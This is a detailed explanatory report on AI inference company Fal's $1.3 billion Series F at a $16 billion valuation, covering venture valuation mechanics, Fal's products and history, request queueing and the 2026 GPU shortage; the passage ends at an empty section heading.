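# Fal's $1.3 billion funding round at a $16 billion valuation

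## Fal and the November 2026 announcement

Fal is a San Francisco company that runs image, video and audio AI models for software developers. Burkay Gur and Gorkem Yurtseven founded it in 2021. On 3 November 2026, the company announced a $1.3 billion investment at a $16 billion valuation, double its April valuation. Stanciuc (2026) gave the main terms in *AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B*, citing Bloomberg. Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that already owned part of Fal, led the investment, which closed in October. Four other investors took part: Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use; T. Rowe Price, a large asset manager; and the investment firms Sound Ventures and HOF Capital.

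The deal was a venture funding round, in which a private company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors. These shares are usually hard to resell because they do not trade on a stock exchange. One investor, the lead, negotiates the price, and the others generally accept the same terms. The round closes when the investors have signed and paid, which may be weeks or months before the company announces it. This round is Fal's Series F, the sixth in the lettered sequence.

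Fal's $16 billion valuation is what the whole company would be worth if every share were worth what the new investors paid for theirs. Nobody paid or offered that amount for the company. *又一千亿AI独角兽诞生！英伟达投的AI推理创企获87亿新融资* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), identifies the figure as a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the new $1.3 billion.

Two of the five investors already knew Fal well. Bessemer had invested in the Series B, and in February 2025 *fal is powering the generative media transformation*, by Bessemer partner Talia Goldberg, described Fal as infrastructure for modern media. Nvidia had joined in the Series D of December 2025, which Fal announced in *Our Series D*. Bessemer could therefore judge the business more closely than a new investor could, but a higher price would also raise the paper value of its existing stake. *Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI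 inference startup doubles valuation to $16B* (Rojas, 2026) points out that Nvidia is both a shareholder in Fal and its main chip supplier.

### Who stated what

Much of the coverage also cites $1.65 billion, which is the combined total of Fal's Series E and Series F. The company announced the two rounds together, according to Tech.eu's *Fal doubles valuation to $16B after $1.3B Series F* (2026). The venture firm Sequoia Capital led the $350 million Series E in April, according to EconoTimes' *Fal Secures $1.3 Billion as Its Valuation Doubles to $16 Billion* (2026). The remaining $1.3 billion is the Series F, the only new money in the autumn.

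The rest of what the public knows about the deal comes from several places, and some of them are firmer than others.

| Statement | Origin |
|---|---|
| The Series E and F together raised $1.65 billion | Fal's announcement, as Tech.eu and Rojas reported |
| The Series F raised $1.3 billion at a $16 billion valuation | Fal, according to 凤凰网; Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc |
| The Series E raised $350 million at an $8 billion valuation | Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes |
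| The two rounds will support the business in 2027, new research and creative experiments | Fal's website, according to 凤凰网 |
| The money will buy computing power and enlarge a team of 185 | Bloomberg, according to 凤凰网 |
| Adobe, Canva and Shopify use Fal's service | Bessemer, according to 凤凰网 |
| Fal had to limit its customers' requests in the summer | Gur, by name, in Bloomberg's report |
| Annualised revenue reached $800 million earlier in 2026 | One unnamed person, in Bloomberg's report |

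Stanciuc, Rojas, EconoTimes and 凤凰网 all repeated figures from Bloomberg's report, so their four articles don't independently confirm the revenue number. Bloomberg got it from one person, whose name and position readers do not know. The size of the round and the valuation are better supported, since Fal itself published the total for the two rounds.

Accounts of what the money is for differ more in tone than in substance. Tech.eu summarised Fal's stated aims as developing generative media technology (software that makes images, video, audio and 3D objects), improving the performance of AI models and finding uses for them in more industries. Bloomberg reported more concretely that the money was for computing power and staff. Gur's explanation fits Bloomberg's account, because he named the surge in customer demand as an important reason for raising so much.

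### What Fal sells

Suppose a shop sells boots through its own app and wants a five-second video of a new pair turning slowly on wet pavement. The app sends Fal a photograph of the boots and a one-sentence description, and Fal's computers send back a finished video, so the shop doesn't have to hire a film crew.

An AI model does the work in between. It is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running the model over a huge collection of examples and adjusting the weights after each batch. Inference is the use of the trained model to turn an input, such as the photograph of the boots, into an output, without changing the weights. A company pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time somebody asks for a video. Fal's business is mainly inference, so both its income and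 its costs rise with the number of requests.

Video models need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw computer graphics that also suit AI models. Five seconds of film at 24 frames a second is 120 pictures, each of which must fit with the next, and producing them takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. A GPU performs thousands of calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor works through a few at a time. The shop probably owns no GPU that could run a large video model, and if it bought some, they would stand idle for most of the day. Fal spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. On its home page, it offers access to thousands of machines with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, all built for data centres.

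The shop's developer reaches those machines through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. The developer writes a few lines of code to name the model, attach the photograph and description, and specify where the app can find the result. Rojas notes that developers reach all of Fal's models through a single API. The shop therefore doesn't have to open an account and learn a new system for each model maker, and if a better video model comes out next month, the developer can try it with small changes to the code. Fal listed more than 1,000 models in September 2026.

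One of them is H3 Max, a video model that Fal adapted from the Chinese company MiniMax's H3. Fal's engineers report that H3 Max generates a five-second video in under three seconds. At that speed, the app could offer the video of the boots to a customer who is still looking at the page. The figure is Fal's own and applies to a model that its staff specially tuned on some of Nvidia's most advanced hardware, so other models in the catalogue may be much slower.

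Some of these models are open-weight, which means anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines, subject to a licence. Others are closed, which means the maker keeps the weights and Fal needs the maker's agreement to offer the model. Fal's engineers can take an open-weight model apart and speed it up, but a competitor can download the same weights and sell the same service. The shop could even run an open-weight model itself, so it would be paying Fal for speed, reliability and not having to look after the machines.

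Fal has two further products for customers with more technical staff. Fal Serverless runs a customer's own model. The customer supplies the code, and Fal allocates GPUs when a request comes in. Fal Compute rents GPU machines to customers, who can use them as they like. According to 凤凰网's summary of its investment note, Bessemer described a similar range of services and added distribution for model makers. A small laboratory with a good video model may have no sales staff, but a place in Fal's catalogue puts the model in front of developers who already have a Fal account.

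Besides Adobe, Canva and Shopify, Fal's customers include entertainment studios, advertising agencies, online retailers and game developers. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, also owns part of Fal through its investment arm, which bought shares in July 2025. The number of people who use the service is less certain. Fal's home page gave a figure of more than 1.5 million developers in September 2026, but *The pivot that paid off*, First Round Review's 2025 interview with Yurtseven, gave a figure of over 2 million. Fal is growing, so it is unlikely to have lost half a million developers in that time, and the two figures probably measure different things. Neither shows how many developers pay.

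### From Python computing to generative media

Before founding Fal, Gur led machine learning at Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, and worked as an engineer at the software company Oracle. Yurtseven, now the chief technology officer, was a developer at Amazon. *fal is Generative Media*, the founders' post on the July 2025 funding round, describes their aim in 2021, before Fal turned to images, as "scaling compute for Python", the programming language most data scientists and AI researchers use. A Python program that runs well on a laptop can be hard to move to a large group of rented machines, so a service that handles the move has obvious buyers.

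The resulting product was a tool for data pipelines, the chains of steps that turn a company's raw records into tables its analysts can use. It worked with dbt, a popular program for building such pipelines, according to *A Technical History of Generative Media*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Yurtseven and Fal's head of engineering, Batuhan Taskaya.

In late 2022, the image generators DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion caught the team's attention. The founders recall being delighted by the pictures but annoyed by the wait. They made Stable Diffusion faster, showed the result to other people, and then let outsiders run the model on Fal's machines, where usage kept growing. Stable Diffusion was the only one of the three they could speed up, because the makers of DALL-E and Midjourney hadn't released their weights. Latent Space names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as Fal's first big success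 after the change.

According to *lessons from gorkem yurtseven*, a summary of the First Round interview, the first ten or so inference customers were building products around Stable Diffusion, and their demand also steered Fal toward images and an API for developers. Another reason was the lack of competition. Robby and Tim write in *Fal's Bet on Generative Media*, the notes to their podcast interview with Taskaya, that most of the industry was rushing toward language models, which produce text, and that the team saw no strong image-generation company selling mainly through an API. The team also recognised early that image and video models run very differently from language models, which left room for a specialist.

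The founders told most of this story in 2025, after the switch had succeeded, and such accounts tend to make a decision look simpler than it was. Yurtseven was fairly frank about the difficulties. The data product was hard to give up because it had paying customers. The founders also lost time by treating the switch as a modest change of workload, although the two products had different buyers and needed different sales messages. The founders' interest in image models dates from late 2022, but Latent Space, in 2025, placed their work on the dbt tool only two years earlier, so the old product seems to have lasted into 2023.

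Fal turned to video next. In February 2024 OpenAI showed the first clips from Sora, its video model, and Fal's founders took them as a sign that customers would soon want video in their products. They expected video models to be in commercial use by the end of that year, called 2025 "the year of AI Video", and had their engineers work on speed again. A five-second clip of the shop's boots takes far more GPU time than a single picture of them, so video was a big step for a company that sells computing. By the time of the Latent Space episode, video made up a growing share of Fal's revenue.

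Fal's staff remained small for a company of this value. It had fewer than 50 people at the time of the First Round interview, 70 in December 2025 and 185 when Bloomberg reported the Series F, or about $86 million of valuation per employee. Fal has also returned to part of its 2021 plan with Fal Serverless, which the founders presented in their July 2025 post. The service runs a customer's own model on as many GPUs as it needs, which is close to what the founders originally set out to do for Python programs.

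## How a $1.3 billion investment sets a $16 billion valuation

Fal's $16 billion valuation is the price Bessemer and Fal agreed on for each new Series F share, multiplied by the total number of Fal shares, including the new ones.

### Pre-money and post-money

Suppose a company has 90 shares and sells 10 new ones for $10 each, raising $100. At that price, the original 90 shares are worth $900, which is the pre-money valuation. All 100 shares are worth $1,000, which is the post-money valuation. The difference is the $100 raised, and the new investors own $100 of the $1,000, or 10%.

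Investors usually use a fully diluted share count, which includes shares that don't exist yet, such as those that employees may buy under their stock options. Including these shares raises the valuation at a given price per share.

The $16 billion means slightly different things on the two definitions:

| | If $16 billion is post-money | If $16 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the earlier shares | $14.7 billion | $16 billion |
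| Value of the company with the new money | $16 billion | $17.3 billion |
| Stake that $1.3 billion buys | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Largest rise in the share price since April | 84% | 100% |

凤凰网 describes the $16 billion valuation as post-money, while Stanciuc and Rojas don't specify whether it is pre-money or post-money. The post-money reading is better supported because venture investors normally quote valuations that way.

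The last row of the table shows why "doubled" can mislead. In April, the $8 billion covered every share that existed after the Series E. Those same shares were worth $14.7 billion in the Series F, 84% more, and the other $1.3 billion of the increase is cash from the new investors. The gain per share is at most 84%. If Fal has granted shares or options to employees since April, the $14.7 billion covers more shares than the $8 billion did, and each share has gained less.

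### Fal's funding rounds

Share prices are available for every round before the Series F. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists them on its *Fal IPO* page. It takes them from Fal's certificates of incorporation, the charters that set out a company's classes of shares. Fal announced the amounts it raised in the Series B, C and D. The valuations from the Series C onward come mostly from press reports.

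| Round | Date | Amount | Lead | Valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series B | February 2025 | $49 million | Notable Capital and Andreessen Horowitz | $332 million | $7.91 |
| Series C | July 2025 | $125 million | Meritech Capital | $1.5 billion | $36.67 |
| Series D | December 2025 | $140 million | Sequoia Capital | $4.5 billion | $85.31 |
| Series E | April 2026 | $350 million | Sequoia Capital | $8 billion | $137.49 and $178.73 |
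| Series F | Closed October 2026 | $1.3 billion | Bessemer Venture Partners | $16 billion | Not public |

Before these rounds, Fal had raised about $8.6 million in seed funding in 2022 and $13.9 million in a Series A in September 2024, when it was worth $97 million. The Series F brought in nearly twice as much as all the earlier rounds together.

An 84% rise on the higher April price would put a Series F share at about $328. Bessemer took part in the Series B, so shares it bought for $7.91 each in February 2025 would now be worth up to 41 times as much on paper. Sequoia also already held shares when it led the Series E in April, four months after leading the Series D. A lead investor that already owns shares still wants to buy new ones cheaply, but an outsider would have valued the company more independently.

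The valuations in the table are also inexact. Dividing $4.5 billion by the Series D price gives 52.7 million shares, but dividing $8 billion by the top Series E price gives only 44.8 million. Fal sold more shares between those dates, so the total should have gone up. The two valuations probably use different ways of counting shares, or one of them is loosely rounded.

### The $250 million report of October 2025

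The table omits one possible round. McNamee writes in *AI startup FAL gains USD4.5b valuation with Sequoia-led funding*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, that Fal secured about $250 million at a $4 billion valuation in October 2025. Fal never announced a round of that size.

Published totals for Fal's funding differ. Fal put its total at $197 million after the Series C, so the $140 million Series D should have brought it to $337 million. But Tech.eu's *Fal raises $140M Series D to power the next era* (2025) gives a total of more than $400 million, and Fundable's *fal*, an entry in a database of startup funding, gives $587 million, which is exactly $250 million more than the expected total.

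The October report most likely describes the Series D before Fal announced it. Fal's Series D press release (2025) calls the round the company's third fundraise of 2025, after the Series B and Series C, so a separate October round would not fit that count. Forge's charter data also shows no extra class of shares, and its amounts up to the Series D total $337 million. The valuation is also consistent with this. Forge's Series B figures imply 41.9 million shares, and adding the shares sold in the Series C and D makes about 47 million, worth $4 billion at the Series D price. That calculation ignores any options granted in between, so the match could be a coincidence.

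If the October report and the Series D are the same deal, Fundable counted it twice. The $250 million in the October report is still $110 million more than the $140 million Series D. Investors may have spent the difference buying shares from employees or early backers, which would bring no money into Fal and create no new shares. Adding $250 million to $197 million would also explain Tech.eu's "over $400 million". No source confirms such a purchase, and the October report may have had the wrong amount.

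### Two prices in one round

The Series E had an unusual structure. On 18 March 2026, Katie Roof of The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge, reported that Fal was in talks to raise $300 million to $350 million at a valuation of around $8 billion. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, added that Fal would sell the shares in two tranches, or portions, with only the more expensive one priced at the $8 billion valuation.

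According to the charter data, Fal sold $150 million of Series E-1 shares at $137.49 each and $200 million of Series E-2 shares at $178.73. Forge gives both sales the same date, 23 April 2026, so Fal's business had probably not changed between them. Some investors got a 23% discount. Their names are not public, but a common reason for such a deal is to reward a lead investor for committing early, while others pay more to get into a popular round.

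A headline valuation normally applies the highest price to every share. With the 44.8 million shares that the $8 billion implies, the results are:

- $8 billion at the E-2 price of $178.73;
- $6.2 billion at the E-1 price of $137.49;
- $7.1 billion at $158.37, the average price that Series E investors paid.

The headline valuation was therefore about 13% higher than the average price supports. A Series F price of $328 would be 84% above the E-2 price but 107% above the April average, so whether Fal's share price has doubled depends on which April price is used.

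Fal's competitor Baseten also used tranches, raising $1.5 billion at valuations of $11 billion and then $13 billion, according to the newsletter Overnight Success. It is unknown whether Fal's Series F also had more than one price. If it did, the $16 billion valuation probably reflects the highest.

### Why one share can be worth more than another

Shares in a venture-backed company aren't all equally valuable, although multiplying the number of shares by one price assumes they are. Founders and employees usually hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The most important of these rights is the liquidation preference, which lets investors be paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or wound up.

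A teaching case by the accounting firm Deloitte, about an invented company called Rose, contains a typical clause. Before common shareholders receive anything, each preferred shareholder gets the greater of two amounts: the share's original price plus any declared but unpaid dividends, or what the share would have earned as a common share. Investors call this a 1x non-participating preference. They can take their money back once ("1x"), but if they do, they can't also share in what remains ("non-participating").

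Fal's preferred shares had these terms in every round through the Series E, according to Forge. All the series also ranked equally, so later investors had no right to be paid before earlier ones. Each preferred share converts into one common share. The shares carry an 8% non-cumulative dividend, which means unpaid dividends don't build up as a debt to the investors.

How much the preference matters depends on the sale price. Suppose the Series F has the same terms and cost $328 a share, and ignore debts and fees.

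- **A sale at $16 billion:** The Series F investors own 8.1% and would receive $1.3 billion either way. The preference makes no difference.
- **A sale at $8 billion:** Their 8.1% would be worth only $650 million, so they would take their $1.3 billion back instead. The E-2 investors would also reclaim their $200 million. The remaining $6.5 billion would give everyone else about $149 a share, 55% less than the Series F price, although the company's value had fallen by only half.
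- **A sale at $2 billion:** Investors have put in about $1.99 billion over all the rounds, and they would take all of it back. Only about $13 million would remain for the founders, employees and other common shareholders.

A Series F investor therefore pays for both a share in Fal and some protection against a bad sale. An employee's common share lacks that protection and is worth less, but the $16 billion valuation counts it at the full Series F price. The preference usually disappears if a company lists on the stock market, because the preferred shares then convert into common ones. Some investors negotiate separate protection for a listing.

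### How far headline valuations overstate value

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), finance professors Will Gornall of the University of British Columbia and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford measured this effect in 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings.

Gornall and Strebulaev's model treats a company's future value as uncertain, with outcomes ranging from a profitable listing to a sale at a loss. In each outcome, the contracts determine how much each class of shares receives. The model then finds the present value of the company at which the newest investors' shares, including their special rights, are worth what they paid. Gornall and Strebulaev added up the values of all the share classes to get a fair value for the company, then compared it with the headline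 valuation.

Headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Common shares, which have none of the protections, were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 unicorns were worth less than $1 billion.

The largest gaps came from generous terms for the latest investors. In 30% of the companies, these investors ranked ahead of all others. In 24%, they could block a stock market listing at a low price, and in 15%, they had a guaranteed return if the company listed. The payments company Square gave such a guarantee to investors who paid $15.46 a share in 2014. When Square listed at $9 a year later, it had to issue them extra shares, which reduced the other shareholders' stakes.

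Dividing Fal's $16 billion valuation by 1.48, which gives about $10.8 billion, is a poor way to estimate the company's value. Through the Series E, Fal's investors all ranked equally and had only a 1x preference, so its headline valuation was probably inflated by less than the study's average. Preferences also matter less when a company is worth far more than it has raised, and Fal has raised about $2 billion, roughly an eighth of its valuation. However, Forge's summary doesn't cover investor guarantees or vetoes for a public listing, and the Series F may have introduced stronger terms.

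The study also does not test whether investors pay too much. Its model assumes that the latest investors paid a fair price for their own shares and corrects only for the differences between share classes. If Bessemer was too optimistic about Fal's business, the company is worth even less than the corrected valuation.

### What Fal has not disclosed

Fal has not published the Series F share price, the number of shares sold or how much each investor paid. The 8.1% stake is shared among all the Series F investors, two of which, Bessemer and Nvidia, already owned shares in Fal. The new shares' liquidation preference, ranking and any rights in a future listing are also unknown. A new charter should eventually show the price and the main preferences, as an earlier one did for the Series E.

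A charter wouldn't show whether part of the $1.3 billion went to existing shareholders through a secondary sale, in which employees or early investors sell their own shares and the company receives nothing. Some companies report these sales separately. When the cloud company Vercel raised $300 million in 2025, the Singaporean investment fund GIC (2025) announced a post-money valuation of $9.3 billion and a separate offer to buy about $300 million of shares from employees and early investors.

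If $300 million of the $1.3 billion had bought existing shares rather than new ones at the Series F price, the investors would still own 8.1% of Fal, but the company would have only $1 billion to spend on computing power and staff. The shares issued before the round would be worth $15 billion, and the share price could have risen by at most 88% since April.

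## How requests are served, and the shortage of computing power in 2026

The amount of computing power Fal needs to buy with its new money depends on how many requests arrive, how long each one occupies a machine, and how long customers are willing to wait.

### The path of one video request

Suppose the shop from earlier wants a five-second video of its boots. When a customer taps a button in the app, the shop's server sends the request to Fal. The app shouldn't contact Fal directly, because it would have to include the shop's API key, the password that lets Fal bill the shop, and someone could extract the key and use it.

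Fal gives the request an identification number and puts it in a queue. Fal's *Asynchronous Inference*, a guide for developers, lists three statuses for a request: queued, in progress and completed. While the request is queued, the shop can see how many requests are ahead of it. All customers who ask for the same model share one queue, which has no maximum length. A developer can also bypass the queue and connect straight to a machine. This is faster, but Fal doesn't retry the request if the machine fails.

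A program called the dispatcher then looks for a free runner, which is a copy of the model loaded on a machine. If every runner is busy, the request waits while Fal starts another. If a runner crashes partway through, the dispatcher can send the request to a different one, up to 10 times. The shop pays nothing for failures on Fal's side.

The runner starts from random noise and refines it over a series of passes called denoising steps. It then converts the result into frames and joins them into a video file. Fal's engineers expect this to take from tens of seconds to minutes at the settings customers normally use.

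The runner uploads the finished file to Fal's content delivery network, a group of servers that store files and send them to viewers. Fal sends the shop a link to the video. The shop can keep checking whether the video is ready, or give Fal an address to notify when it is. According to Fal's *FAQ*, the company keeps the file for at least seven days by default. Anyone with the link can open the file unless the shop changes Fal's default access settings.

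### Cold starts and automatic scaling

If no runner is free, Fal has to start a new one, and the resulting delay is known as a cold start. Fal's *What Is a Serverless GPU Cold Start?* (2026), by product lead Alex Matthews, measures it from the moment the system asks for a machine until the runner can accept a request. Three things happen in that time:

1. The runner waits for a free GPU.
2. The machine downloads the software that the model needs, unless it already has a copy.
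3. The runner loads the model's weights into the GPU's memory and prepares the model for use.

A machine loads a model's weights faster from its own disks, at 10 to 15 gigabytes a second, than from Fal's central store, at 1.5 to 8 gigabytes a second. Reading a 20-gigabyte model could therefore take under two seconds or more than 13. Machines delete old files to free up space, so the first request after a quiet night may be slow again.

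In August 2026, Fal's engineers measured cold starts for WAN 2.1, an open-weight video model, on an H100. Without special preparation, the third step took 275 seconds. About 203 of those seconds were spent on a trial run and on compiling, which translates the model's calculations into efficient code for one type of GPU. The engineers then saved the compiled code and a repacked copy of the weights for later runners to reuse, which cut the time to 96 seconds.

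Those figures leave out the wait for a GPU. With the wait included, the faster version took between 115 and 267 seconds. The engineers attributed the variation to competition for GPUs on a shared account, since the work on the model itself took about the same time in each run. In the slowest run, waiting for a GPU probably took longer than loading the model.

Fal's home page, *Generative media platform for developers*, advertises "no cold starts", but Matthews writes that Fal encounters them on its own systems every day.

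One remedy is to keep spare runners ready. Fal's system starts runners as requests arrive and, by default, shuts each one down after 60 seconds without work. Customers who host their own models on Fal can change these settings. For example, they can keep a minimum number of runners on at all times, or a fixed number more than they currently need. If a customer using 20 runners keeps five spare and five more requests arrive, those requests start immediately and Fal begins preparing five more runners. Matthews describes one customer whose needs jump from 20 GPUs to 60 within a few minutes, when its users wake up.

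Spare runners cost money even when idle. Customers who host their own models pay for that time, but those who use Fal's ready-made models pay only for generation, so Fal bears the cost of idle machines and cold starts. TBPN Digest's *Fal co-founder on generative media demand surge* (2025), a summary of an interview with Gur, reports that Fal kept its GPUs overnight despite low traffic, to be sure of having them when demand returned.

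### Three products and two kinds of ready-made model

Fal's three products divide this work between Fal and the customer in different ways.

| | Model APIs | Fal Serverless | Fal Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer supplies | An input, such as a photograph and a description | Its own model and code | All the software |
| Who starts and stops runners | Fal | Fal, following the customer's settings | The customer |
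| What the customer pays for | Generation only | The time a runner spends loading, working, idle or shutting down | Rented GPUs, by the hour |
| What limits simultaneous requests | A cap that Fal sets for each account | The number of runners the customer allows and Fal can find | The size of the rented cluster |

The three products also compete for chips. While Fal is renting a GPU to a research laboratory through Fal Compute, that GPU can't make videos for the shop. Serverless customers normally share a pool of GPUs and may have to wait when others are using it heavily, but they can reserve GPUs for their own use. Fal must approve each account before it can host models on Serverless, which gives the company some control over demand.

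Other companies host some of the ready-made models, so these don't run on Fal's GPUs. Fal labels them "Partner API". It forwards the shop's request to the partner and returns the result. Under Fal's *API Services* terms, the shop accepts that its photograph and description will go to the partner. The partner also controls whether the model is available, and an older version of Fal's FAQ warned that Fal could not guarantee availability.

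For partner-hosted models, Fal mainly provides a common API and a single bill. If the partner runs short of chips, Fal can't fix the delay by renting more GPUs, and Fal's engineers can't make the model faster. A closed model may run on GPUs that Fal controls if the model's maker agrees. The share of Fal's business that goes through partners is not public, so it is unclear how much of Fal's demand the new computing power could serve.

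### Why waiting times climb near full use

A host that pays for its GPUs around the clock wants them to be busy, but customers wait much longer when nearly all of them are. Suppose one machine makes videos that take a minute each on average, and requests arrive at random. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a video starts:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average generation time

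Here *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50%, the average wait is one minute. At 90%, it is 0.9 / 0.1, or nine minutes. Random arrivals sometimes come in bursts, and the machine can only work through the resulting queue when it would otherwise be idle. A machine that is busy 99% of the time has almost no idle time, so its queues clear slowly.

Requests wait less when a group of machines shares a queue, because a new request can go to whichever machine is free first. The waits below use the same assumptions, and the ten-machine figures come from the standard formula for several machines.

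| Share of time busy | Average wait, one machine | Average wait, ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |
| 80% | 4 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 95% | 19 minutes | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 99% | 99 minutes | 9 minutes 38 seconds |

Sharing lets a large host such as Fal keep its GPUs busier than a company with one machine can, for the same wait. But waits still climb steeply once the machines are nearly fully busy. If ten machines are 90% busy, 10% more requests make them 99% busy and the average wait about 14 times as long. These figures assume that generation times vary a lot. If every video took exactly a minute, the waits for one machine would be half as long but would climb just as steeply.

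If requests arrive faster than the machines can handle them, the queue keeps growing. If ten machines each handle one request a minute and 11 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by one request a minute. After ten hours, about 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about an hour to reach the front.

Normally, Fal would start more runners long before that. If it can't get more GPUs, it can let everyone wait, raise prices or limit how much each customer uses. A new account can currently run two requests at once. The cap rises automatically with the customer's spending over the previous four weeks, up to 40, and larger customers can negotiate more. Fal can also set separate caps for models in high demand.

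Requests above the cap stay in the queue, and other customers' requests can go ahead of them. This stops one customer with 10,000 requests from holding up everyone else, though it adds no capacity. The cap also limits how much Fal can sell. If each video takes a minute, a new customer with a cap of two can make 120 videos an hour, and one with a cap of 40 can make 2,400. Faster models ease this limit. At the three seconds per video that Fal reports for H3 Max, the new customer could also make 2,400 an hour.

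The older FAQ listed the same cap of 10 for every user. New customers now get fewer than 10, while regular buyers can get 40. The new system favours customers who spend more, but Fal may have introduced it before the shortage, so it isn't firm evidence of one.

### The shortage of 2026

Gur's account of the summer fits the queueing example. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that Fal reached a point where it was "not able to serve our customers and had to rate limit them". It is unclear from the quote how many customers were affected, or whether Fal lowered its usual caps or restricted particular models. Fal's founders also told the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, that the industry ran out of computing power in April 2026.

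Fal has just raised $1.3 billion to buy computing power, so it has a reason to emphasise its need, but other evidence also points to a shortage. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers the chip industry, the main obstacle in 2025 was a lack of data centres, the buildings that house and power the chips. By early 2026 that problem had eased considerably, and chip production had become the limit instead. By mid-2026, financing was becoming another major obstacle, because companies needed money to buy the GPUs they wanted to offer on a large scale.

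Companies much larger than Fal were also short of computing power. The investor Tunguz quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying that OpenAI was giving up some projects for lack of capacity. In September, Raghuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Investing in Gimlet* that companies were leasing GPUs at record prices and that AI providers were tightening their rate limits. All four work for Andreessen Horowitz and were explaining an investment in another AI company, so their post is weaker support for the founders' account than an outsider's would be.

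Individual contracts give a better idea of prices. Rallies, a stock market site, reports that an AI laboratory agreed to pay Alpha Compute, a small company that rents out GPUs, $32.2 million to use 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs for two years. The contract covers 8.83 million GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour), or about $3.65 per GPU-hour.

Customers were also eager to sign with QumulusAI, another small supplier. BTW Media reports that they signed deals worth $124 million for 1,280 GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. They committed $21.9 million upfront, although QumulusAI had not yet disclosed which data centre would house the machines. The deals average about $97,000 per GPU, or $3.69 an hour if the contracts run for three years.

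Two small suppliers aren't enough to establish a market price, and neither contract shows how prices changed during the year. The claim of record prices therefore depends on Andreessen Horowitz. The shortage is better supported, because SemiAnalysis describes the same problem from the suppliers' side and customers were paying in advance to secure chips.

Fal's difficulties also began before 2026. In September 2025, Gur described a limited supply of H100s, and Fal was keeping its GPUs overnight. Keeping idle GPUs makes sense for a company that may not get them back in the morning, but if many companies do it, fewer are available to everyone else.

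### Where Fal gets its chips

Fal appears to rent most of its GPUs from cloud companies. In May 2026, it named the largest of these, Amazon Web Services (AWS), as its preferred cloud provider. In its announcement, Fal did not say how many GPUs were involved, but said that the arrangement would take effect in phases during 2026. The rollout was therefore still under way when Fal ran short of computing power that summer.

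A "preferred" supplier need not be the only one. AWS would not name Fal's previous suppliers when VentureBeat asked. The same article quotes Tigris, which stores data for Fal, as saying that Fal runs "a global fleet of GPUs across many clouds". It also notes that customers can buy Fal's services through Google Cloud's marketplace, though this doesn't show that Google supplies any of Fal's GPUs.

Emir Lise, who leads Fal's partnerships for computing power, called AWS a "global scale and reliability layer" for the systems Fal already had. His post, *fal and AWS*, calls the deal a strategic partnership. VentureBeat goes further and describes Fal as moving its operations to AWS. Renting from several clouds lets Fal look for available GPUs in more places, but a runner starts slowly in a data centre that doesn't yet have a copy of the model.

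AWS also designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, which could make Fal less dependent on Nvidia. But low-level code written for Nvidia's GPUs doesn't run on Trainium, so Fal's engineers would have to adapt each model. VentureBeat lists Trainium among the chips Fal could use through AWS, but that doesn't mean Fal runs its video models on them.

Fal has described its fleet only in general terms. Training Data's *The Rise of Generative Media* (2025), a podcast episode with the founders, mentions a "globally distributed GPU fleet" that ran more than 600 image and video models. Neither the episode's description nor Fal's home page gives the number of GPUs or separates those Fal owns from those it rents. Fal bears the risk that any GPUs it owns will lose value when Nvidia releases better ones, while the cloud company bears that risk for rented GPUs once the lease ends.

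### What $1.3 billion buys

At Alpha Compute's price of $3.65 per GPU-hour, $1.3 billion would pay for about 356 million GPU-hours, enough to run nearly 41,000 GPUs for a year, though these figures would be quite different at other prices.

| Price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | GPU-hours for $1.3 billion | GPUs for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.89 | The lowest price Fal advertised for its own rentals in September 2026 | 688 million | 78,500 |
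| $2.38 | Nvidia's four-year contract with the cloud company Lambda | 547 million | 62,400 |
| $3.65 | Alpha Compute's two-year contract for B200s | 356 million | 40,700 |

The Lambda price comes from Sacra's *Lambda hosts 18,000 GPUs for NVIDIA*, which puts that contract at $1.5 billion. Fal's $1.89 is a starting price and probably applies to the oldest chip on offer, the H100. The B200 contract is the best guide to what Fal would pay for modern chips, but a customer with $1.3 billion could probably negotiate a lower price than one spending $32 million.

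Fal won't spend all of the $1.3 billion on GPUs in one year, because it also has to pay for new staff and make the money last into 2027. Spread over two years, the full sum would pay for about 20,000 B200s.

Fal could secure many more GPUs by using the money as a deposit. Alpha Compute's customer paid $7.5 million upfront, 23% of the contract, and QumulusAI's customers committed 18%. On similar terms, $1.3 billion would cover the upfront payments on contracts worth $5.6 billion to $7.4 billion. Fal would have to pay the rest from future income. With annualised revenue of $800 million earlier in the year, it couldn't safely promise anything close to those amounts, but even a smaller deposit could reserve more GPUs than the cash alone would rent.

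Such contracts would make another summer like 2026 less likely. But if GPU prices fell, Fal would still owe the old price while new competitors paid less, and if its customers left, it would be paying for idle machines. Renting for short periods avoids both problems but leaves Fal exposed to shortages. A large cash reserve gives suppliers more reason to trust Fal with a long contract and lets Fal keep paying through a few bad months.

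### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

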